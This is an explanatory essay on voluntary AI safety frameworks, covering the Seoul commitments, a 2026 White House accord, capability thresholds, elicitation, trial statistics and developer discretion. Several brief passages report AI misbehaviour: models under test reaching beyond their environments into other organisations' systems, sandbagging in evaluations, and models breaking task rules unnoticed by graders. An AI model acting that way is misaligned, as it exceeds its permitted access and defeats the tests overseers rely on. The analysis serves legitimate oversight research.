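# How voluntary AI safety frameworks leave testing depth and capability thresholds to each developer

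## What voluntary frameworks fix and what they leave open

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Companies give these policies various names, such as "frontier AI framework" and "safety and security framework". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review with advisers from 30 countries, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one. Some laws now refer to these frameworks, but developers still write the contents.

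The core of a framework is an if-then promise. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will put certain protections in place before going further. Because the same ability often has good and bad uses, developers set thresholds instead of refusing to build capable models at all. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of biology, where a model that speeds up the discovery of medicines may also make it easier to create a biological threat.

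A developer might set its biology threshold at the point where a model can give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. The developer can't observe this directly, so it runs evaluations, which are tests or studies that give evidence on whether the model has reached the threshold. An evaluation may be a set of questions about laboratory work, or a trial in which some volunteers plan a task with the model and others plan it with only the internet. The difference between the two groups' results measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

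The results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, further training or more computing time. A model that fails when asked one plain question may succeed with a search tool and twenty tries. If the evidence puts the model at the threshold, the developer applies safeguards: limits on who has access, training that makes the model refuse certain requests, monitoring of use, and protection against theft of the model itself. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened their safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

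### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, as well as France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, Abu Dhabi's G42 and China's Zhipu.ai. In February 2025, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, bringing the total to 20.

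*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, contains eight commitments. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk from its model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. Each also promised to explain how it arrived at its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and check whether a model has crossed or is close to crossing a threshold. Companies should take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

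The text sets no thresholds and leaves companies to choose what kind of threshold to use. A note at the end allows them to define one by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or some other factor, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.

This latitude matters because the two kinds of threshold require different evidence. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a threshold of intolerable risk concerns how likely and how severe the harm is once safeguards are in place. A model with a dangerous capability can still pose little risk if its safeguards keep people from misusing it. A developer that uses capability thresholds needs good tests of the model. One that uses risk thresholds also needs to know who might attack, how often, and how well its safeguards would hold,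 which is much harder to establish.

Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deployment and throughout its life, but before and during training only "as appropriate". Their assessments should cover the model's capabilities, the context of its use, the effectiveness of the safeguards and, again "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations. The text sets no number of tests, standard of elicitation or minimum amount of time. Signatories must also explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all". A company could meet this requirement by writing that no outsiders take part, but it would then have to reconcile that answer with another passage, in which signatories affirm that they will use both internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults).

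The promise on halting is the strongest in the document. Signatories will continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no available measure can keep the risk below the threshold, they will, in the words of the UK government's press release, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". A halt therefore depends on where the threshold lies, how much risk remains and whether further measures would help, and the company judges all of these itself. It may also revise its approach as the science develops, provided it publishes the change and its reasons. The text contains no penalty and assigns no outside body to check compliance.

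### The White House accord

All six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 were already on the Seoul list, though Nvidia was a later addition to it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence in general.) President Trump signed alongside the heads of five of the companies (Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Before the signing, according to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached beyond their test environments, and in four of Anthropic's cases the models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

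The accord consists mainly of four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full. Each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. These controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems without being told to. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company deals with the findings.

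None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or obliges a company to hold back a model. On this wording, a company could have all four in place without writing down what level of ability it considers dangerous. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a developer with a limited set of tests runs all of them as planned.

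Under the accord, each company selects and pays its own auditor. The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standard, testing methods or reporting rules, and does not require the results to be published. The accord also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The National Law Review regards these gaps as understandable in a short voluntary document, but also as the accord's principal weakness. Business Standard's *US AI accord* likewise found no common auditor and no single testing methodology.

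In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials would examine frontier models before their release, according to a law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord gives the government neither that role nor any other supervisory one, and it carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and they accepted that it may in time make sense to turn the four layers into law. Whether the accord narrows any developer's choices therefore depends on what those meetings produce.

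On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a body of officials, and put Jay Clayton at its head, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The Force has 120 days to report, until the start of February 2027. By early December it had held its first meeting, where it commissioned a study of risks and set up committees on incident reporting and response, on critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. That list does not include testing methods or thresholds. In an interview summarised in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton indicated that his priority is incident reporting, which he may make mandatory. A duty to report incidents would help officials learn of failures after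 the event, but it would not specify how developers must test models before release.

The Force then met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027. They are also to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by the January date. This could mean one minimum shared by all six companies, which would be the first common standard to come out of the accord, but it could equally mean that each company writes its own. The report includes no auditor's name, test method or threshold.

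### Four open choices

Together, the two documents commit a developer to having thresholds, tests, safeguards, an auditor and a board committee, but they leave the developer four choices about the substance of these commitments.

1. Which risks count. The Seoul text refers to "severe risks" without listing them, and the accord names a few fields without saying how bad an outcome in each must be. A risk that a developer leaves off its list gets no threshold, and probably no serious test either.
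2. Where the threshold lies. One developer might draw its line in biology at help for a beginner with a known pathogen, another at help for an expert with a new one. Bengio and colleagues found no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for linking that amount to a level of capability, so neither developer could show that the other was wrong.
3. How and how deeply to test. Testing depth covers the range of tests, the number of attempts, the elicitation, the time and the use of outside testers.
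4. What follows from the result. A developer may respond to a crossed threshold with monitoring, restricted access, a delay or a halt, and it decides for itself whether the response is enough.

Testing depth is the least visible of the four, and it can change the result of an evaluation. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a developer that tries once has a 5% chance of seeing it succeed. With 20 tries, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and with 50 it is about 92%. Two companies with the same model and identically worded thresholds could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the commitments it made at Seoul.

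The choices also interact. A strict threshold gives little protection if the tests are too weak to show that a model has reached it. Even thorough tests give little protection if a bad result has few consequences. Anyone who compares two frameworks only by their thresholds may therefore rank the less protective one higher.

Bengio and colleagues think this variety makes coordination and standards harder but may, over time, reveal which approaches work best. People take one of three positions, depending largely on how they weigh these effects. Some would let each developer keep making all four choices, arguing that it knows its own models best and that nobody yet knows the right thresholds or tests. Others want common minimum thresholds and a common way of measuring them, with any developer free to be stricter. Governments took a step in this direction at Seoul, where 27 nations agreed to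 develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A third group would leave the choices with developers but have outsiders check the tests and the conclusions. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, floated a similar arrangement in which independent auditors would report to company boards and officials would keep the power to verify.

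## How a written threshold becomes a release decision

Before a developer can use a threshold in its safety framework to decide whether to release a model, it has to choose which threat scenario to guard against, how to word the threshold, and which measurable results will stand in for it. It also has to choose how hard to push the model in tests, what score counts as a warning, how wide a safety margin to leave, and who makes the final judgement.

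Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, the company first runs automated tests, adds costlier work with human experts if it wants more evidence, and then reaches a "holistic judgment" on whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI has since added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws, but it still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

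### From a threat to a test score

OpenAI starts by deciding which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if a model could plausibly lead to severe harm, OpenAI can measure the ability involved, the harm was out of reach with older tools such as those of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or irreparable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its newer document also covers much smaller disasters, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. That wording is close to the wording of the California law OpenAI must follow.

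OpenAI tracks only dangers it can measure, so a danger that nobody knows how to test for gets no threshold, however serious it might be. The company keeps a separate list of abilities that don't meet its criteria but need more research. One is sandbagging, where a model does worse in tests than it would in real use. Sandbagging would undermine every later step toward a release decision.

The lower of OpenAI's two biology thresholds, called High, is the point where a model gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" without defining them, so each developer has to judge how much help is too much. Developers also choose the baseline. If a developer compares its model with other tools available today, the measured uplift can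 stay flat or shrink as those tools improve, even while the model's absolute ability keeps growing. Fixing a baseline year avoids this, but the comparison becomes less realistic over time.

The developer then picks its indicators, the measurable results that stand in for the threshold. OpenAI uses scores on automated tests, and for each test it sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the dangerous level. The developer also decides which tests to combine, since the Forum found no agreement on what mix of evidence is enough.

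Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe the thresholds that companies have produced this way as ad hoc and thinly justified, and note that companies often check them with internal tests that outsiders can't inspect. They also show what a full link between a test and a danger would look like. For each route to an attack,

expected yearly harm = N × P × h

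where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by a success. A test score is informative to the extent that it tells the developer how much the model would raise one of these numbers.

When an attack succeeds only if every stage does, P is the product of the chances of success at each stage. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of five stages has about a 3% chance overall. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 90% brings the total to just under 6%, while a model that does so at all five brings it to 59%. A high score on a test of one stage therefore doesn't show whether the increase in risk is modest or enormous. For biology, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the public evidence was too limited to fill in the equation at all.

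### What passing and failing can show

Failing a capability test can show that a model is below a threshold, but passing one doesn't establish that the model has reached it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, including its safety test results) explains why. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, which any model at the dangerous level ought to pass. If a model fails, Anthropic concludes that it is below the threshold. If the model passes, the test can no longer be used to rule out the dangerous capability. Anthropic also has harder "rule-in" tests, but even passing one of those doesn't settle whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI likewise holds that passing an evaluation doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold.

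On one set of virology questions, for example, human experts averaged 22.1% and Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%. The model clearly passed, but answering multiple-choice questions is very different from guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models scored close to the maximum on most public question sets like this one, well above the experts. Developers can therefore no longer use those sets to rule out dangerous capabilities, and high scores on them were never strong evidence of danger.

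A model's failure on a test is more informative, but only if the testers tried hard to draw out its abilities. OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could achieve by using the model's most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work). If it plans to release the model for anyone to download, it should also try training the model further. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what people will later get from the model.

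The scaffold alone can change a test result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a task in which the model had to make a piece of software run faster. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. By Anthropic's rough conversion, a 200-fold speedup represents about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours, so the model's result was equivalent to less than a day's work with the standard scaffold and more than a week's work with the experimental one.

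Pushing a model harder during testing can also inflate its score. Anthropic's scaffold keeps prompting the model to look for further improvements, and this often led models to break the task's rules in ways the grading software missed. Anthropic dropped two variants of this task for that reason.

### The arithmetic of attempts

Even with a good scaffold, the result depends on the number of attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.8³, or about 51%.

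Developers have to work in reverse, from a known test result to the true success rate. If a model fails all n attempts, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with that result (the upper 95% bound) is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts | Chance of no success if the true rate is 20% | Upper 95% bound after no success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
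| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 14% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 10% |

A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of about a quarter. Getting the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate under 5% takes 59 attempts with no successes, and getting it under 1% takes 299.

How low the bound needs to be depends on the threat scenario. A success rate of 1% could be enough for someone attacking computer systems, who may be able to run a model hundreds of times at little cost and keep whatever works. It is of little use to an attacker who needs months in a laboratory for each attempt. Anthropic's cyber tests for Opus 4.5 gave the model 30 tries at each challenge. When all 30 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 10%, which is fairly weak assurance against an attacker who can make a thousand tries.

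More attempts don't make up for weak elicitation. A hundred failures with a bad scaffold give a precise estimate only of how the model performs with that scaffold. The failures also share whatever is wrong with the set-up, so they aren't independent, and the true bound is looser than the formula suggests.

### An expert trial just short of its line

Trials with human participants come closer to the real danger than automated tests do, but they are expensive, so developers run them with few people. Anthropic's virology trial for Opus 4.5 shows how much the small number of participants matters. Anthropic asked experts with doctoral-level training to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. One group had an earlier version of Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and the other had only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring rubric.

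Anthropic decided in advance that either of two results from the group using the model would be an important signal: an average score more than twice that of the internet-only group, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The table shows Anthropic's figures alongside those from trials of two earlier models. The third column is the average score divided by the uplift.

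| Model | Average score with model | Implied score without it | Uplift | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32× | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82× | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97× | 5.8 |
| Preset signal | | | above 2× | below 4.5 |

Opus 4.5 therefore triggered neither signal, and Anthropic counted the trial among the results below its rule-out threshold. The uplift ratio was very close to the cutoff. It would have been above two if the internet-only group had averaged 0.333 instead of about 0.339. Trial conditions can easily change an average by more than that. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and Anthropic attributes the newer control group's better performance to the extra time.

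Anthropic's written account of the trial gives neither the number of participants nor a confidence interval, the range of true values that the data reasonably allow. A different Anthropic trial, in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, gives a rough idea of that range. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that this second trial had groups of 8 to 10 people. *Primers • Claude 4*, a set of notes on the Opus 4 system card, gives a spread of 13 percentage points around each group's average.

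If the virology trial had ten people per group and individual scores varied by about 13 points, the 95% interval for uplift would run from roughly 1.5 to 2.6 for Opus 4.5 and from about 1.3 to 2.5 for Opus 4. These intervals are illustrative, since the real groups may have been larger or the scores less varied. But with the same spread in scores, Anthropic would have needed something like 3,000 experts per group to distinguish a true uplift of 1.97 from one of 2, which is more than any developer could recruit.

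On these assumptions, the trial would show that the model helps experts, because the whole interval lies above 1. It wouldn't show whether the true uplift is above or below 2, or even that Opus 4.5 helps more than Opus 4. A measured uplift of 2.03 would have been practically the same evidence, but it would have triggered the signal.

A more cautious rule would require the top of the interval to fall below the threshold. With ten people per group, the measured uplift would have to be about 1.5 or less, which Sonnet 3.7 would have met and the other two would not. Anthropic had to decide whether uncertainty should count for or against a rule-out. It compared only the average with the threshold, which let uncertainty count in favour of a rule-out.

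In Anthropic's defence, it did not base the decision on the ratio alone. The company regards both signals as very conservative, because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and participants still averaged nearly six. It also warns that skill at writing a protocol may correlate poorly with skill at carrying one out. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the model was below the threshold, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. They also mean that a trial of individual experts writing text is only a rough proxy for that threshold, and that its result would have been hard to interpret whether it was above or below the line.

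The failure counts look noisy too. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of later Anthropic tests, lists an average of 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with the later, more capable Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on automated tests of creative and computational biology, so chance or different trial conditions probably explain part of the rise in failures. If Anthropic kept the same scoring, Mythos Preview's average is below the 4.5 that the company set as a signal in the Opus 4.5 trial.

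### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Developers sometimes treat a model as having reached a capability threshold because they can't show that it hasn't, a practice called precautionary classification. OpenAI reports that it has done this without direct evidence that a model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, which concerns help to people with basic technical training. *Primers • Claude 4* reports that in the acquisition trial, people with the model scored 63% on average and people without it 25%, an uplift of 2.53. Anthropic's line was 2.8, but the company considered the result "sufficiently close". Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, was released at the same time under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, as Anthropic announced.

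The numbers are consistent with this, because the interval around 2.53 includes 2.8 on either reading of the 13-point spread. The interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 if the spread describes individual scores, and from 1.4 to 4.4 if it is the margin of error on each average.

But the result of the virology trial six months later was even closer to its threshold. Opus 4.5 reached more than 98% of the relevant figure and Anthropic treated it as under the threshold, although it had treated Opus 4 as over at 90%. The decisions don't contradict each other, because the two trials concerned different thresholds and Anthropic weighed other evidence in both cases. But they show that Anthropic had no fixed safety margin, such as a rule that any result within 10% of a threshold counts as over it. In its newer document, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but also gives no figure.

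OpenAI applied the precaution in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's Critical threshold. A model at that level can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI reached this conclusion after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, without waiting for more complete results.

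The consequences were also open to interpretation. For a model at the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI tightened its security, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused the internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. It presented these steps as a way for development to continue safely. Whether they satisfy the framework depends on two questions that OpenAI answers itself: whether "cannot rule out" triggers the same duties as "has reached", and whether the new controls amount to a Critical standard.

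Precautionary classification puts protections in place before anyone has proved that they are necessary, but the safeguards also turn away some legitimate users and slow down research. Developers therefore have a reason to use it sparingly, and they don't always apply it when in doubt. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, records that the company judged the models to be below its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic reached this conclusion even though it called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

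### Who makes the final judgement

At OpenAI, the automated test results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as attacks by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may stop there, so a weak automated test can end the inquiry before any outside expert has tried the model.

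OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. At Anthropic, one internal team tests the model and writes a report, a second team critiques the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At both companies, the chief executive is therefore responsible for commercial success and also for deciding, alone or with another official, whether a model is too dangerous to release as planned.

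Their judgement matters more as models become too capable for the tests to rule out a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. An automated set of research tasks could rule this out only if the model scored below 0.6, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Anthropic turned to a survey of 18 staff members, none of whom believed that the model could do the whole job. But the rule for this survey was lenient. The result would still have supported ruling out the threshold if eight of the 18 had said yes, as long as the median estimate of the productivity gain stayed below threefold.

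For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on another survey, this time of 16 people and with no cutoff set in advance. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. All five either had an easier or different standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the system card's summary gives the result as 0 of 16.

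The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings. But Anthropic describes no similar check on the 11 whose answers supported ruling out that the model had reached the threshold, so the follow-up could only increase their number. The company called this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it prepared the sabotage risk report that the threshold would have required, without accepting that the model had reached it.

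A holistic judgement is also hard for outsiders to retrace. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that current models were "significantly far away" from its higher threshold for biological and other weapons, and elsewhere that it could not rule out that threshold as clearly as it would like. A reader can't tell which view mattered more in the decision. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the later system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3, but thought the process behind it was breaking down and could not be relied on to give the right answer for Opus 5.

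## The case for letting each developer choose

Supporters of developer choice can accept that judgements like these are uncertain, but they argue that a common rule would have to rely on the same uncertain evidence and would be harder to correct. The Frontier Model Forum defends variety along these lines, although its members are developers with a commercial interest in keeping control. Officials have explained their preference less fully. Trump was content for the accord's signatories to be "policing each other". When Anthropic (2026) explained why it rewrote its safety framework, it described a political climate that puts competitiveness and economic growth first.

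### What developers know

A developer trains the model, decides who can use it and sees the test results before anyone else, so it is well placed to judge which tests are worth running. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers choose different methods depending on their resources, the abilities they expect a model to have and how they plan to release it.

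Which tests a developer needs can depend heavily on how it plans to release the model. A company that lets anyone download its model can't monitor users or cut them off, as it could if it offered the model only through its own service, so it has more reason to test what happens when outsiders retrain it. Requiring the same tests for both kinds of release would waste effort on one or miss something in the other. The Frontier Model Forum applies similar reasoning to outside testers, whom developers may bring in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

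This argument supports letting developers choose their tests more strongly than it supports letting them choose their thresholds. Knowing a model well doesn't qualify a company to decide how much risk the public should bear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) concedes this point and calls for public debate and a wide range of views on which trade-offs are acceptable. A government could therefore set the acceptable level of risk and still leave the choice of tests to the people who know the model.

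### Tests that stop working

The science of testing is also immature. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* warned that small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly change a score. If a rule set a passing score but not the wording, testers could influence the result by choosing the wording themselves, and if it set both, the test would measure how well models handle one particular wording.

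Even a good test may not stay useful for long. If the law had required developers to rule out danger using one of the public virology question sets, almost every new model would now score too high to pass, and the results would show little about which models were more dangerous. More realistic tests are so slow that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic supported one such test, a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous.

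Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds is the best practical evidence for this argument. When it published its first framework in September 2023, it hoped it would be clear when a model reached a threshold, and that this would help it persuade other developers and governments to act. By February 2026, Anthropic had found the levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. In biology, it couldn't make a strong argument either that the risk was low or that it was high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

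This evidence needs some caution because Anthropic was justifying a decision to loosen some of its commitments. Besides ambiguity, it cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and safeguards that a company would struggle to put in place alone. More importantly, Anthropic had chosen these thresholds itself. Its difficulties suggest that any company or government that fixes a threshold early is likely to get it wrong. A company can probably correct the mistake faster than a government can.

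An early threshold can prompt a developer to prepare, even if nobody can say exactly when a model crosses it. Anthropic, for example, credits its framework with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content.

### Trying several approaches at once

If nobody yet knows the right method, it is useful to try several. For example, according to the Frontier Model Forum, in 2025 Anthropic measured uplift against a baseline of what was available in 2023, while Amazon used the research and tools available at the time of the test. A fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards, but a moving one allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up.

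For example, suppose a rule allows each new model to raise the chance of an attack by up to 10% over what existing tools already make possible. Seven such models could nearly double the chance (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) without any developer breaking the rule. If a regulator had imposed this moving baseline on everyone, developers might never have measured the total increase. As long as some developers use a fixed baseline, they will still measure it.

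Developers learn from experience and from each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later built similar biology filters, according to Anthropic. Google DeepMind's third version, presented in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), drew on lessons from using the earlier two and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In April 2026 the company added lower capability levels, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. Williams and Freund welcome this kind of revision in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, and argue that the industry "shouldn't settle prematurely on a specific approach".

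But a method doesn't necessarily work just because companies copy it. A food regulator can check whether a rule change works by counting salmonella in meat before and after it. AI developers are trying to prevent rare disasters, so a few years without one wouldn't show whether a threshold was good or poor. Comparing different methods can still help developers evaluate the tests themselves, for example by showing whether a quick test predicts the result of a laboratory trial or whether outside experts find abilities that automated tests missed, but it can't establish how much risk is too much.

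### The danger of a shared mistake

A common threshold could also be wrong, and every developer that relied on it would then make the same mistake. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point out that fixed rules require a regulator to know in advance which actions and outcomes to specify. Their example is a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems. A system can still discriminate by picking up the same pattern from postal codes, and the ban might stop developers from finding and fixing the problem.

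Variety in thresholds might make it less likely that every developer gets them wrong. Suppose there are five developers, and any threshold has a 20% chance of being dangerously lax. If all five share one threshold, there is a 20% chance that they are all wrong. If each chooses independently, that chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

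Which of these numbers matters depends on how the harm would come about. Variety offers a lot of protection if one careful developer can discover a danger and warn the others in time, but it makes a disaster more likely if one carelessly released model is enough to cause it. Much of the concern about biological weapons is of the second kind, because an attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards.

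Developers' choices aren't independent. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' biology thresholds were mostly "slight variations on the same core" idea, which is whether a model could substantially help people with limited scientific expertise. If that idea is mistaken, most members are already making the same mistake.

### When regulators leave the method to firms

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, offer a general theory of when governments should let firms choose their own controls. They distinguish three kinds of rule. A government can require a particular technology or practice, such as a specific device for controlling pollution. It can require a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical. Or it can require firms to plan, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. Under American food safety rules, for example, a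 processor must identify where contamination could occur, set its own limits at those points, monitor them and keep records.

The best choice depends on whether the government can measure results cheaply and on how alike the firms are. Firms count as alike only if they operate in similar ways and their technology is stable over time.

| | Results cheap to measure | Results hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
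| Firms alike, technology stable | Rules on results or technology | Rules on technology |
| Firms varied or technology changing | Rules on results | Rules on planning |

The results of AI development are clearly hard to measure, and the technology changes quickly, which puts it in the bottom right of the table. It is less clear that the firms differ much. Coglianese and Crum emphasise the huge range of AI systems, from cancer screening to driverless cars, but safety frameworks concern a small number of companies that build fairly similar general-purpose models. One of the chemical safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 sites. A regulator could know 20 AI developers much better than it could know 25,000 sites. The case for leaving methods to AI developers therefore depends mainly on the speed of change.

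The theory also gives only limited support to voluntary commitments. Under management-based regulation, the law requires firms to plan, and usually to carry out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to work out when firms would do this without being forced. In the model, a firm plans voluntarily if it expects the net gain from carrying out the plan to exceed the cost of planning. Once it has planned and knows the actual net gain, it carries out the plan voluntarily if that gain is positive. Coglianese and Lazer think that in most cases neither condition holds, so the government has to require both steps.

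For an AI developer, C is the cost of testing. M includes the company's benefits from safeguards, such as fewer incidents and a better reputation, minus the costs of delays and lost users. A company would suffer only a small part of the harm from a pandemic, so M can be negative for safeguards that would be well worth having for everyone else.

In the model, a strict rule can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm that plans has a 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving, so E(M) is $100,000 and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose planning also has a 10% chance of turning up a measure that benefits only the public, and the government would make the firm spend $2 million on it. E(M) falls to −$100,000, so the firm does better by not planning.

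Anthropic described a similar incentive in its own framework. Williams and Freund explain that declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have committed the company to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so it had a reason not to make the declaration. Supporters of flexibility can cite this as a reason not to attach automatic consequences to thresholds. Coglianese and Lazer argue instead that if a government forces firms to act on what they find, it also needs to require some planning and make that planning visible, so that firms can't avoid finding anything.

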